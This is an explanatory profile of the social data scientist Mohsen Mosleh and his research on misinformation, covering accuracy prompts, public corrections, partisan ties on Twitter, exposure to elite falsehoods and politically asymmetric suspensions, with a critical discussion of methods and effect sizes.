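# Mohsen Mosleh on misinformation, AI fact-checking and the persuasive power of language models

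## Mosleh's career and how he measures misinformation

Mohsen Mosleh is a social data scientist at the Oxford Internet Institute, a University of Oxford department devoted to the social science of the internet. He studies how misinformation spreads on social media and what changes people's minds about it. Misinformation here means false or misleading content, whether or not the person sharing it knows it is false. Mosleh almost always works in teams, most often with the behavioural scientists David Rand and Gordon Pennycook. The three and other colleagues published a 2021 paper in *Nature* on short reminders to think about accuracy before sharing news. In 2026 Mosleh, Rand and Thomas Renault published a study of people who ask the AI systems Grok and Perplexity to check posts on X, formerly Twitter.

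He came to the subject from engineering. His Wolfson College, Oxford, profile, *Mohsen Mosleh*, records that he spent five years as a systems and software integration lead before his doctorate. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Associate Professor in Social Data Science appointed* (2024) adds that his doctorate, from the Stevens Institute of Technology in New Jersey, was in engineering with a minor in data science, and that he also holds an MBA from Sharif University of Technology in Iran. At Stevens he studied networks in the abstract. In *Fair Topologies*, Mosleh and Heydari (2017) simulated how norms of fairness emerge and found that the network features that mattered most were how sharply a network divides into communities and how unevenly connections are spread between ordinary members and hubs. He then worked as a researcher in Yale's psychology department and at the MIT Sloan School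 of Management, where he worked with Rand and is still a research affiliate. The addresses on his papers place him at Yale in early 2018, at MIT Sloan by February 2020 and at the University of Exeter Business School by February 2021. He was a senior lecturer at Exeter, and had also been a fellow of the Alan Turing Institute, when Oxford hired him as an associate professor from October 2024.

### A model of intuition and cooperation

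Much of this work draws on the dual-process view of the mind, which separates quick intuition from slower, more effortful deliberation. Mosleh and Rand (2018), in *Population Structure Promotes the Evolution of Intuitive Cooperation and Inhibits Deliberation*, used it to ask whether people cooperate by instinct or by self-control. Earlier laboratory games had suggested that people's gut response is to cooperate, and that deliberating makes them more selfish when they will never meet the other player again. A replication across many laboratories raised doubts about this finding, but Mosleh and Rand reply that 66% of its participants under time pressure failed to respond in time.

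Their model simulates 100 agents who play the Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours in a network. An agent who cooperates loses 1 point and gives its partner 4. Two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn nothing, and a defector who meets a cooperator gains 4 while the cooperator loses 1. In a single game, an agent always scores higher by defecting. With probability *p*, however, the two agents play the game repeatedly without end. An agent can then always defect, or it can play tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. Two tit-for-tat players average 3 points a round, and any pair that includes a constant defector averages zero.

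An agent acting on intuition responds the same way to one-off and repeated games. It can tailor its response only by deliberating, which lowers its payoff by an amount between 0 and 1 that the simulation draws anew for each encounter. Four numbers define an agent's strategy: its probabilities of playing tit-for-tat by intuition, after deliberation in a one-off game, and after deliberation in a repeated game, and *T*, the largest payoff reduction it will accept to deliberate. After each round of games, one randomly chosen agent copies a neighbour's strategy, with higher-scoring neighbours more likely to be copied. Occasionally, the agent adopts a random new strategy instead.

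Only two strategies ever come to dominate. Intuitive defectors, who never cooperate or deliberate, win where repeated games are rare. Dual-process cooperators win once repeated games are common enough; they cooperate by instinct but switch to defection when deliberation reveals a one-off game. In a densely connected population, the highest cost of deliberation they accept is *T* = 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that a game is repeated. This is the average saving from deliberation, because defecting in a one-off game saves the 1 point that cooperation costs, and one-off games occur with probability 1 − *p*. If 70% of games repeat, the agent accepts a cost of up to 0.3, and since every cost between 0 and 1 is equally likely, it deliberates in 30% of its encounters.

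Mosleh and Rand added a network, placing the agents in a ring and varying how many neighbours each one had. With fewer neighbours, the dual-process cooperators took over at lower values of *p* and deliberated less. Both effects come from clustering. Agents copy their neighbours, so in a sparse network agents with the same strategy end up next to each other, and cooperators mostly benefit other cooperators. Clustering also makes deliberation less valuable, because an agent that works out when to cheat is surrounded by agents with the same strategy, who cheat at the same moments. Cooperation won at every value of *p* when agents had fewer than four neighbours, four being the ratio of cooperation's benefit to its cost. The pattern held on three other standard types of network, which suggests that sparseness drives it and that the network's exact shape matters little.

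The result depends on the rules of the simulation. Mosleh and Rand note that the opposite type of agent, which defects by instinct and cooperates after reflection, can succeed under other assumptions about how much effort thinking takes. When agents learn by reinforcement, repeating what has worked for them, fewer connections make intuitive defection more likely, the reverse of the 2018 finding.

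### Rating news sites instead of single claims

To study misinformation on social media, researchers first need a way to measure it. Judging every post separately is slow, and professional fact-checkers check only a small part of what people share, so Mosleh's teams often rate the source of a story rather than the story itself. In *Cognitive reflection correlates with behavior on Twitter*, Mosleh, Pennycook and colleagues (2021) used 60 news sites that fact-checkers had already rated for trustworthiness. These included sites that invent stories, hyper-partisan sites with misleading coverage of real events, and reputable mainstream outlets. The team downloaded their participants' tweets, expanded the shortened links, and scored each link to one of the 60 sites by that site's rating. Other researchers take the ratings from panels of lay raters. Links to poorly rated sites count as low-quality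 news, which serves as a proxy for misinformation.

Suppose a user posts 200 times in a month, and eight of the posts link to rated sites: five to a broadcaster with a score of 0.9, two to a hyper-partisan site with 0.3, and one to a hoax site with 0.1. The user's average link quality is (5 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.3 + 0.1) ÷ 8, or 0.65. A second common measure is sharing discernment, the difference between how much high-quality and how much low-quality content a person shares, which here is five links minus three, or two. If the user shared twice as many links to each site, the average would stay at 0.65, but discernment would rise from two to four and the number of low-quality links from three to six.

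If one of the other 192 posts is a screenshot with a made-up claim about a vaccine, the score does not change, because the post has no link. If one of the two hyper-partisan links leads to an accurate report of an election result, it still counts as 0.3. A sound article shared with a false comment counts as 0.9, and a link to a hoax counts against someone who posted it to mock it. These errors may cancel out in a comparison of large groups, but only if they are about equally common in each group, and we cannot tell that from the link data alone.

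The method also leaves out most activity. In the cognitive reflection study, 1,619 people had posted a total of 1,871,963 public tweets. Only 11,295 of those tweets (about 0.6%) linked to any of the 60 sites, and fewer than half of the users (728) had posted such a link.

### Survey answers and actual sharing

A cheaper way to study sharing is to show people headlines in an online survey and ask which ones they would share. A fair objection is that people may not do what they say they would. Mosleh, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Self-reported willingness to share political news articles in online surveys*, tested this objection using answers from 993 Americans in the control groups of two earlier experiments. The participants were recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. Together, the experiments used 75 political headlines, some true and some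 false, with some favourable to Democrats and others to Republicans. For each headline, the team calculated what fraction of participants were willing to share it. They then searched Twitter for every tweet from January 2016 to early March 2019 that contained all the words of the headline, and added up tweets and retweets.

They found 68 of the 75 headlines on Twitter. The correlation between stated willingness to share a headline and the logarithm of its actual shares was 0.47, and an extra 17 percentage points of willingness went with ten times as many shares. (The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures of 67 items, a correlation of 0.44 and 20 percentage points.) Excluding headlines with ten or fewer shares lowered the correlation to 0.36. Both groups also shared false headlines less than true ones. A correlation of 0.47 is respectable for this field, but it means that the survey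 answers account for only about 22% of the variation in the logarithm of shares.

The study analysed sharing by headline and never observed whether the person who said "yes" to a headline went on to share it. The result therefore supports using surveys to predict which headlines will be shared more, but leaves open whether they predict who will share them. It also does not validate survey experiments on remedies. Mosleh and his co-authors point out that a warning might change what people say in a survey and have no effect on Twitter, where friends, news events and other people's reactions compete for attention. The survey answers date from the end of the period, so participants may have favoured headlines that were already popular. The team thinks this unlikely, since popularity online fades fast and familiarity seems to make people less willing to share a story. In one of the two experiments,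 participants also read in the instructions that the fact-checking site Snopes had checked 75% of the headlines, which could have made them think about accuracy.

### Cognitive reflection and behaviour on Twitter

The cognitive reflection study avoided the first of these problems by linking people's survey answers to their accounts. Cognitive reflection is the tendency to check a first, intuitive answer. Psychologists measure it with questions such as "If you overtake the person in second place in a race, what place are you in?" Many people think "first", but the answer is second. The study addressed a disagreement between psychologists who hold that reasoning mostly serves to justify what people already feel and those who think it improves everyday judgement. The evidence for the second view had come almost entirely from surveys.

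In June 2018 Mosleh and colleagues recruited 2,010 Twitter users through Prolific, a pool of paid survey participants. They answered seven such questions and gave their Twitter usernames. Some entered celebrities' usernames, so the team dropped the accounts with the most followers. Of the 1,901 people who remained, 43% were British and 18% American. The team then compared their test scores with their public behaviour on Twitter, adjusting for age, gender, ethnicity, politics, country, education, income and time spent on the survey.

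People who scored one standard deviation higher followed about 13% fewer accounts. They were somewhat more likely to tweet links to any of the rated news sites (odds ratio 1.135), and the sites they linked to were more trustworthy. This last effect is small, with a coefficient of 0.078 (p = 0.019 before any correction for multiple tests), compared with −0.177 for political conservatism in the same regression. Higher scorers also tweeted more about politics and less about giveaways and prizes. The team had expected reflective people to use fewer emotional words, but they used more negative ones.

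The team's most striking claim is that the accounts people follow show a "cognitive echo chamber". The 1,860 accounts with at least 25 followers in the sample fell into two clusters. High and low scorers both followed the smaller one, which included Barack Obama, Donald Trump and BBC Breaking News, while mostly low scorers followed the larger one. But the ten most followed accounts in the larger cluster are British shops and bargain sites, such as Aldi, Poundland and a page for free samples, so a simpler interpretation is that its followers are largely people looking for discounts. Followers' average income and gender also strongly predicted which cluster an account belonged to, and the team advises caution in interpreting these averages because they are closely correlated.

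This design does not show that reflection causes better sharing. An interest in news, a habit of reading or well-informed friends could lead people both to do well on such tests and to follow reliable outlets, and the team measured none of these. Training people to reflect might therefore not change their feeds. Unlike the typical Twitter user, the participants had also volunteered for a paid survey.

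### Experiments on real accounts

A field experiment tests what changes behaviour by intervening in people's ordinary setting, here their own social media accounts. The researchers first list accounts that fit the question, such as those that have recently linked to low-quality news sites. They randomly assign each account to a treatment or control group, so that the two groups differ only by chance in politics, habits and everything else. The treatment might be a private message, a public reply or a new follower, usually from an account the researchers run. Over the following hours or days, they collect both groups' public posts, score the links as above, and compare the averages. *Experiments Using Social Media Data*, a book chapter built around one large Twitter experiment, describes using the platform both to recruit subjects and to deliver treatments.

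*Incentivizing News Consumption on Social Media Platforms Using Large Language Models* (2024) had a sample of 28,457 American Twitter users who posted about sport, entertainment and lifestyle. Bots replied to their tweets to try to interest them in verified and politically balanced news.

Large samples are necessary because people assigned to a treatment often don't receive it. Suppose researchers send a message to 500 of 1,000 accounts and a quarter of the recipients read it. If reading it raises a person's average link quality by 0.04, the average for the whole messaged group rises by only 0.01. Comparing only the readers with the control group would lose the benefit of randomisation, since people who open messages from strangers may differ from those who don't. *Experiments on Social Media* (Aridor, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025), a technical guide for economists, therefore covers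 data on compliance as well as outcomes. Spillover can also shrink the measured difference if a treated user has followers in the control group and the treatment affects them too.

Consent is the hardest ethical question. Asking users first would reveal the purpose of the message and limit the sample to volunteers, so researchers would no longer be recording ordinary behaviour. Ethics committees therefore sometimes waive consent. Yale's committee did so even for the cognitive reflection study, whose participants had knowingly provided their usernames. In a field experiment, users may not know that they are in a study and may mistake a researcher's bot for a person. The argument for a waiver is that the posts are public and the intervention is slight, often just a message from a stranger. But the recipients have not agreed to take part, and the experiment aims to change what they say in public.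 In *Public attitudes towards social media field experiments*, Straub, Burton and colleagues argue that the growing use of such experiments makes it necessary to rethink current research ethics.

Researchers also depend on the company that owns the platform. Mosleh and colleagues chose Twitter for their 2020 study because its programming interface, through which outside software requests data, made most sharing visible to anyone. But it returned only the latest 3,200 tweets per user, so the data covered a shorter period for very active users. *Incentivizing News Consumption* describes its experiment as feasible on Twitter "at the time of the study". Researchers can avoid relying on the company by using a browser extension that rearranges the feed on the user's own screen, as *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) describes. Users have to sign up for it, which eases the worry about consent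 but again limits the sample to volunteers.

Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) argue in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* that randomised trials alone are not enough for this field. Even a well-run trial that messages a few thousand scattered accounts can only show how those people react. If a platform sent the same message to everyone, users would also react to each other's changed behaviour, and publishers might change what they produce.

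## Twitter experiments on accuracy prompts, corrections and political ties

Mosleh's best-known field experiment comes at the end of a paper made up mostly of surveys, *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online* (Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues, 2021). He shares first authorship with Gordon Pennycook and Ziv Epstein. The team studied why people share false news and whether an accuracy prompt can stop them. An accuracy prompt, also called an accuracy nudge, is a short message or question that leads people to think about whether content is true before they share it.

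### What people believe and what they would share

The team showed 1,015 Americans 36 real headlines from social media. Half were true and half false, and half favoured each party. One randomly chosen group judged whether each headline was accurate, and the other said whether they would consider sharing it. The first group rated true headlines as accurate 55.9 percentage points more often than false ones. In the sharing group, the gap between true and false headlines was only 5.9 points. Political match had a larger effect on sharing than on accuracy ratings. Participants were 10.1 points more likely to rate a headline as accurate if it suited their party, and 19.3 points more likely to consider sharing it. For example, 15.7% of Republicans thought the false headline "Over 500 'Migrant Caravaners' Arrested With Suicide Vests" was accurate, but 51.1% would have considered sharing it.

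Mistaken belief cannot explain a gap that large. When the team asked people how important it was to share only accurate news, the most common answer was "extremely important", which suggests that they don't care more about their party than about the truth. Pennycook and colleagues proposed that people care about accuracy but don't think about it while scrolling, because social media draws their attention to likes, followers and group loyalty.

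Researchers can use an accuracy prompt to distinguish between these explanations, because reminding people about accuracy should change nothing if they don't value it. In three survey experiments, participants rated the accuracy of a single non-political headline, supposedly as a pretest for another study, and then said how likely they were to share a series of political ones. In the first two experiments, sharing discernment was 2.0 and 2.4 times as high as in the control group. Willingness to share false headlines fell by about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, while willingness to share true ones barely changed. The result held in the third experiment, which used a more representative sample. Some participants in that experiment rated how funny a headline was, which had no effect, so a warm-up question that isn't about accuracy is not enough.

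### Inattention, confusion and intent

Another survey experiment estimated how much inattention, confusion and intent each contribute to the sharing of false headlines. The control group only said which headlines they would share. The treatment group rated each headline's accuracy immediately before saying whether they would share it, so that they would not overlook accuracy. If *C* is the proportion of false headlines that the control group would share and *T* is the proportion in the treatment group, the fraction of sharing due to inattention is (*C* − *T*) ÷ *C*. The remaining fraction, *T* ÷ *C*, is divided between false headlines that participants would share and had rated accurate (confusion) and those they would share despite rating them inaccurate (intent).

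The estimates were 51.2% for inattention, 33.1% for confusion and 15.8% for intent. For every 100 false headlines that the control group would share, people who rated accuracy first would decline to share about 51. They would still share the other 49, believing about 33 of them and disbelieving about 16. Mosleh gave figures of about 50%, 35% and 15% in an Oxford Internet Institute podcast in February 2025.

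These estimates are uncertain. The main analysis used only about 400 people, and the team thought of the calculation after running the experiment, for which it had preregistered a simpler test. The 95% confidence interval for inattention runs from 38.4% to 62.0%, and its lead over confusion is not statistically significant (p = 0.098). Someone who has just marked a headline as false may also be embarrassed to say, one question later, that they would share it anyway. The calculation counts that reluctance as restored attention, which would overstate inattention and understate intent. The false headlines were also fabrications that Snopes had already debunked. With more plausible falsehoods, confusion would presumably account for more.

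### The message from CookingBot

To test the prompt on real behaviour, the team listed 136,379 Twitter users who had retweeted links to Breitbart or Infowars, two right-leaning sites that fact-checkers rate as highly untrustworthy. Twitter allowed an account to send private messages only to its own followers, so the researchers set up accounts with innocuous names such as "CookingBot" and followed the people on the list. About 8% followed back. After screening out likely bots and people who posted too few links to rated sites, the team had 5,379 users.

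The researchers planned to send each user one private message that thanked them for following and asked how accurate a single non-political headline was. They did not expect replies, but hoped that reading the opening question would be enough to make users think about accuracy. They randomised the day each message went out and compared the links that newly messaged users posted in the next 24 hours with those posted by users who had not yet been messaged. They scored each link by the trustworthiness of its site.

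Before the message, the links averaged 0.34 on a scale where Breitbart scores 0.16, Fox News 0.39 and the *New York Times* 0.93. The message raised the average by 0.007, or 2.1%. If we leave out the days on which users would not have posted anyway, the estimate is 4.8%. Sharing discernment, the number of links to mainstream sites minus the number to untrustworthy ones, was 2.8 times higher after the message. The ratio is large because these users had been posting almost as many links to untrustworthy sites as to mainstream ones. The gain was 0.059 links per user per day, or about one link a day for every 17 users.

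The improvement came from plain retweets, which made up 72% of the sharing, while posts that included users' own words did not improve. This fits the inattention explanation, since retweeting takes little thought.

Pennycook and colleagues are open about the messy statistics behind the result. They ran the experiment in three waves, preregistered no plan for the first and different plans for the others, and realised at the end that none of the plans gave valid causal estimates. The users linked to a rated site on only 47% of days, and the message might have changed whether they posted. The team therefore ran 192 analyses with different reasonable choices, and 82% of them showed a significant improvement. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on one lucky choice, though all 192 use data from the same 5,379 people. The lack of a comparison message is a more serious gap, and I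 think it is the weakness in the design most worth fixing.

Nobody knows how a message on another subject would have affected the same users. But many of them probably never opened the message, so the effect on those who read it may have been larger. The team's simulations also suggest that the benefit could grow as followers see and pass on better links.

### Small effects that fade

In *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?* (2021), Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden tried to replicate a survey on COVID-19 headlines that Pennycook and Rand had run with colleagues other than Mosleh. With 701 participants, they found no effect of the accuracy prompt (p = 0.67), although the sample had a 90% chance of detecting an effect three-quarters the size of the original. As planned, they then recruited 882 more people. In the pooled sample, the prompt increased discernment (p = 0.017),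 but only to 1.4 times the control group's level, compared with 2.8 times in the original. They did not correct for testing the data twice, and a Bayesian test found only weak evidence for the effect.

Roozenbeek and his co-authors suspected that the effect of accuracy prompts might wear off after the first few headlines. Pennycook and Rand (2022) responded in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach* with a meta-analysis of all 20 relevant experiments, published or not, that their group had completed between 2017 and 2020, with 26,863 participants. Prompts reduced the intention to share false headlines by 10% and had no significant effect on true ones. The effect was somewhat larger for the first four headlines but persisted through the rest. Including unpublished studies removes publication bias, but the group that developed the prompts ran all the experiments, and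 survey sessions that last minutes can't show whether the effect lasts longer.

The strongest evidence on how long accuracy prompts work comes from two advertising experiments in which Mosleh took no part. Lin, Pennycook and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads*, report that a team at Meta replaced a few ordinary adverts with accuracy prompts in a trial with 33 million Facebook users. Among people who had shared misinformation the week before, the chance of sharing any in the hour after the first prompt fell by 2.6%. Over the full three weeks, during which users got about three prompts, the prompts had no detectable effect. On Twitter, an academic team showed people about three prompts a day for at least eight days, and the chance of sharing low-quality content fell by 3.7% to 6.3% among active users who had shared it before. Prompts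 therefore seem to work for a short time and to need repeating. It is not known whether users would start to ignore them after several months.

A platform could avoid this fading by asking about accuracy every time someone shares a post. Jahanbakhsh, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Lightweight Interventions at Posting Time to Reduce the Sharing of Misinformation*, tested this in a survey with 1,668 participants. The question reduced the sharing of false headlines and, to a lesser degree, of true ones. They point out that such a change can be beneficial even if discernment doesn't improve. Suppose someone shares 20% of the true posts and 10% of the false posts in a feed with equal numbers of each. If both rates drop by five points, discernment stays the same, but the proportion of the person's shared posts that are false falls from a third to a quarter.

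### Do prompts work on conservatives?

In the COVID-19 replication, the prompt had a significant effect on Democrats but not on Republicans. The difference between the parties was not itself significant, so it was unclear from this result whether Democrats and Republicans respond differently. In 2022 a group led by Sander van der Linden, one of the replication's authors, wrote in a letter to *Psychological Science* that prompts had "little to no effect" on Republicans. If this were true, it would be a serious objection, because much of the misinformation that researchers study in the United States circulates on the right.

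The two sides then agreed to analyse the same data together. In *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines*, Cameron Martel and colleagues (2024) pooled 21 experiments with 27,828 participants and ran 70 models, which differed in how they defined a Republican or conservative, whom they excluded and which prompts they covered. Prompts improved Republicans' discernment in all 70 models, though in half of them the effect was significantly smaller than for Democrats. In *Collaboration finds accuracy 'nudges' decrease misinformation-sharing*, a Cornell University release, Fleischman (2024) reports that prompts reduced false sharing by 3.3% to 14.6% for Republicans and 7.6% to 19.1% for Democrats.

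This refutes the claim of "little to no effect", but the teams still disagree about whether the effect is really smaller for Republicans. The asymmetry appeared with the single-headline question, the prompt that CookingBot sent. The users in the CookingBot experiment were overwhelmingly conservative, but the quality of the links they shared still improved slightly. Pennycook and Rand reanalysed the data and found no sign that the effect depended on ideology, though the sample had so few liberals that they were mostly comparing more conservative people with less conservative ones.

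Researchers outside both camps have also found small effects. Offer-Westort, Rosenzweig and Athey (2023), in *Battling the Coronavirus 'Infodemic' Among Social Media Users in Kenya and Nigeria*, recruited Facebook users to answer questions from a Messenger chatbot. Among the 10,531 people in the main stage, an accuracy prompt reduced intentions to share false COVID-19 posts by 4.9%, or 2.3 percentage points. Warning flags and links to related articles, both used by platforms, had no effect. In the United States, Calianos, Seo and colleagues (2024) found that a prompt modestly improved discernment among people who share political news. Making participants feel more warmly towards the other party had no effect on their sharing, which is evidence against the idea that partisan hostility drives it.

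The effect of accuracy prompts depends on what people already know, because someone who believes a false story will still share it after thinking about accuracy. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (2025), a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, cites a study in 16 countries in which prompts improved sharing intentions in some places but not in those where more people believed the misinformation. People who believe a false story need to be told that it is false.

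### What happens after a public correction

Mosleh, Martel and colleagues (2021), in *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking*, tested how such a correction affects the person who receives it. They found 2,000 Twitter users who had shared false political news, then replied publicly to the false posts with links to fact-checking sites. They thought a correction might remind people about accuracy, as a prompt does, and improve what they share next. But it might instead make them defensive or turn their attention to how they look to others.

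The results favoured the second prediction. After being corrected, users retweeted news from lower-quality sites, and their retweets had a stronger partisan slant and more toxic language. The posts they wrote themselves did not change significantly. The private message had also affected only retweets, but it had improved them.

The corrections backfired in behaviour, but the experiment did not measure belief. A corrected user may have accepted that the story was false and still retweeted angrier material about something else. The result is therefore compatible with studies of belief, which have mostly tested whether people trust a false claim more after seeing it debunked. Nieman Lab's *Someone wrong on the internet* (2021) notes that those studies have found little evidence of this. The experiment also did not measure the effect on other people who read the public replies. If a correction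 persuades enough of them, it could do more good than the harm it causes in one user's retweets.

The two Twitter experiments do not establish that private reminders help and public criticism hurts, because their messages differed in several ways at once and we cannot tell which of these differences matter. CookingBot sent private messages about a neutral headline to people who had chosen to follow it, and accused nobody. In the correction experiment, a stranger publicly told users they were wrong about a political matter.

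### Does the wording matter?

*You're Definitely Wrong, Maybe* (Martel, Mosleh and Rand, 2021) tested whether gentler or more detailed corrections work better. In a survey experiment, people who had said they would share a false story received a correction that was either direct or hedged, with either a simple or a detailed explanation. Neither hedging nor detail made much difference to whether people replied, or to whether they accepted or resisted the correction. People who scored higher on analytic thinking and on actively open-minded thinking were more accepting, whatever the style of the correction.

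This suggests that people who write corrections need not put much effort into tone. Tone may still matter on Twitter, though, because users there have followers watching them, unlike the survey participants.

### Who follows and blocks whom

Who sees a correction depends partly on their social ties. Americans online mostly follow people from their own party, but this could result from shared hobbies, location or the platform's recommendations. In *Shared partisanship dramatically increases social tie formation in a Twitter field experiment* (2021), Mosleh, Martel, Dean Eckles and Rand isolated the effect of party by creating accounts that identified as Democratic or Republican and randomly assigning 842 users to be followed by one of them. Users were roughly three times as likely to follow back an account from their own party as one from the other party, and this preference was similar among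 Democrats and Republicans.

Martel, Mosleh and colleagues (2024) used a similar design in *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter*. They found that users were 12 times as likely to block an account from the other party as one from their own in the first experiment, and about four times as likely in the second. Here, Democrats blocked Republicans more than Republicans blocked Democrats. On the Oxford Internet Institute podcast, Martel suggested that this may be because Democrats more strongly dislike low-quality or toxic posts, which the Republican profiles in some of the studies shared more often.

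A third experiment tested triadic closure, the tendency of two people with a mutual connection to connect with each other. Triadic closure is hard to study by observation, because friends of friends also tend to be similar and to meet more often. In *Tendencies toward triadic closure*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Mosleh, Eckles and Rand (2025) had accounts follow Twitter users and randomised whether each account already shared a mutual connection with the user. A mutual connection made users 35% more likely to follow back. Triadic closure can happen without any political motive, but in a network already sorted by party, most friends of friends will belong to the same party, so it should make the existing clusters denser.

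Together, these experiments suggest who is likely to see a correction, although none of them tracked corrections through a network. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite earlier findings that people accept corrections more readily from friends than from strangers. But a user's friends mostly share their politics and may see nothing wrong with a false story that flatters their own side. People in the other party are more likely to object, but users tend not to follow them and often block them. Their corrections will therefore often come from strangers, as in the debunking experiment, or not arrive at all. Accuracy prompts avoid this problem when the platform delivers them, because they can reach users regardless of their connections.

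## Who shares misinformation, who is penalised and what gets engagement, 2022 to 2025

The accounts people follow determine which falsehoods and corrections they see. Mosleh's earlier studies scored users by the news sites they linked to, so they missed people who read without posting and false claims that politicians make without a link. *Measuring exposure to misinformation from political elites on Twitter* (Mosleh and Rand, 2022) instead scored users by the accounts they follow. Its "elites" are public figures and organisations, including politicians, celebrities, campaign groups and media outlets.

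### From fact-checks to an exposure score

The falsity score uses the archive of PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation that rates statements on a six-step scale. Mosleh and Rand turned the steps into numbers: 1 for "True", 0.8 for "Mostly True", 0.6 for "Half True", 0.4 for "Mostly False", 0.2 for "False" and 0 for "Pants on Fire", the label for ridiculous falsehoods. A public figure's falsity score is 1 minus their average rating. For example, a senator with one statement rated True, one Half True, two False and one Pants on Fire has an average of 0.4 and a falsity score of 0.6.

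A follower's exposure score is the average falsity score of the rated accounts they follow, weighted by how often each account tweets. For example, someone might follow a senator who has a falsity score of 0.6 and tweets 300 times every two months, and two other figures with scores of 0.3 and 0.2 who each tweet 100 times in that period. The follower's exposure score would be (300 × 0.6 + 100 × 0.3 + 100 × 0.2) ÷ 500, or 0.46.

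Mosleh and Rand scored 816 elites who had Twitter accounts and at least three fact-checks by late October 2020. They then randomly sampled 5,000 of the 38 million users who followed at least three of these elites. Users with higher exposure scores linked to less trustworthy news sites. The standardised coefficient was −0.73 when professional fact-checkers rated the sites and −0.54 when a politically balanced panel of laypeople did. These users also tended to be more conservative (0.75), and their tweets contained somewhat more toxic language and moral outrage.

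Adjusting for ideology barely changed the relationship between exposure and news quality, but adjusting for exposure almost eliminated the relationship between ideology and news quality. This suggests that which conservatives or liberals a person follows matters more than the person's own ideology. But the team estimated both exposure and ideology from the accounts people follow, so a regression can't separate them cleanly.

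More extreme users had higher exposure scores among both conservatives and liberals, but the relationship was much stronger for conservatives (0.83) than for liberals (0.16). The original abstract wrongly said there was no such relationship among liberals, and Mosleh and Rand (2022) corrected this three weeks later in *Author Correction*. The difference between conservatives and liberals remained when the team estimated ideology from the news users shared.

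These are correlations, so they don't show that following an unreliable politician makes people share worse news. People who already like dubious news may seek out such politicians. The score also excludes content that reaches users through retweets and recommendations.

Another problem is that PolitiFact chooses which statements to check. Suppose two politicians each make 90 true statements and 10 false ones. If PolitiFact checks eight false and two true statements by one, and four false and six true statements by the other, their falsity scores are 0.64 and 0.32, even though they are equally honest. Mosleh and Rand acknowledge that a liberal bias at PolitiFact could explain part of the partisan difference. They find it somewhat reassuring that the scores also correlate with the lay panel's ratings, but the panel rated news sites, so its ratings don't show whether PolitiFact chose statements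 fairly.

Lasser and colleagues (2022) provide a better check in *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites*, which covers 3.4 million tweets by American, British and German politicians. They looked at the trustworthiness of the sources that politicians linked to, so their result doesn't depend on PolitiFact's choice of statements. From 2016 onwards, Republicans in Congress increasingly linked to untrustworthy sources, and the gap between them and Democrats widened. The gap between left and right in Germany and Britain was smaller and roughly stable. This supports the partisan difference among American politicians, but it doesn't validate any individual politician's falsity score.

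### Suspensions after the 2020 election

Mosleh, Qi Yang, Tauhid Zaman, Pennycook and Rand argued in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (*Nature*, 2024) that if one political side shares more misinformation, a platform that penalises misinformation will penalise that side more, whatever the platform's politics. They were responding to a common complaint among American conservatives that the higher number of suspensions on their side proves social media companies are biased.

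According to the study's Oxford press release, *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024), the team identified 100,000 Twitter users who had shared election hashtags in October 2020. From these it randomly sampled 4,500 who had used #Trump2020 and 4,500 who had used #VoteBidenHarris2020, and recorded the news links each had shared in the month before the election. By July 2021 Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group (about 880 accounts) and 4.5% of the Biden group (about 200), a ratio of 4.4 to 1.

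The Trump group had also shared about four times as many links to low-quality news sites. The team used the same 60 sites from the cognitive reflection study, rated by eight fact-checkers. Because conservatives might reasonably distrust those ratings, the team also used ratings from 970 laypeople, giving Republicans and Democrats equal weight, and the gap was again about fourfold. This panel gave fairly high ratings to the *New York Post* and the *Daily Mail* as well as to the *New York Times*, according to *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*. The Trump group still shared more low-quality news when the team counted only the Republican panelists' ratings.

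This makes it hard to attribute the result to liberal raters. Laypeople may give a site a low rating because they have never heard of it, but that wouldn't explain why professional fact-checkers produced the same pattern.

The team then simulated a neutral rule that gave users a 1% chance of suspension each time they shared a low-quality link. It suspended 2.41 times as many Trump users as Biden users. Techdirt's *Researchers Confirm* quotes both figures from the paper. Under such a rule, the total risk of suspension after sharing *n* low-quality links is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or 9.6% for 10 links and 33.1% for 40.

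The simulated ratio of 2.41 is well below the real one of 4.4, but the difference may not be due to bias, because the ratio depends heavily on the type of suspension rule. Suppose ten blue users share 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 6 low-quality links in a month, and ten red users share 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 9. The red group shares 38 links, twice as many as the blue group's 19. A platform that suspends everyone with five or more links suspends four red users and one blue user. If it suspends everyone with at least one link, it suspends nine red users and seven blue users. Both rules ignore party, but the red group has four times as many suspensions as the blue group under the first rule and only about 1.3 times as many under the second.

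The team estimated that the Trump accounts were also more likely to be bots, which platforms have good reason to remove. Iyer (2024), in *New Studies Shed Light on Misinformation, News Consumption, and Content Moderation*, reproduces a chart with the team's conclusion that political orientation is "not a unique predictor" of suspension.

The study cannot show what motivated Twitter, because the researchers did not know why it had suspended each account. Moderators could have produced the same figures whether they wanted to silence Trump supporters or were applying a neutral rule. To tell which, researchers would need to check whether Twitter treated Trump and Biden supporters alike when they broke the same rule equally badly. Even that would not rule out bias in the choice of rules, since a company could decide to punish whatever its opponents do most. According to Mosleh's press release,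 the analysis does not rule out bias. The study shows only that unequal suspensions are not enough to prove bias.

The paper, as excerpted by Techdirt, distinguishes disparate treatment, in which a company treats similar users differently because of their politics, from disparate impact, in which a neutral rule affects one group more. The team argues that disparate impact is justifiable here because reducing misinformation and bots is a legitimate goal. That is a value judgement, and people who think platforms shouldn't police misinformation at all will reject it even if they accept all the data.

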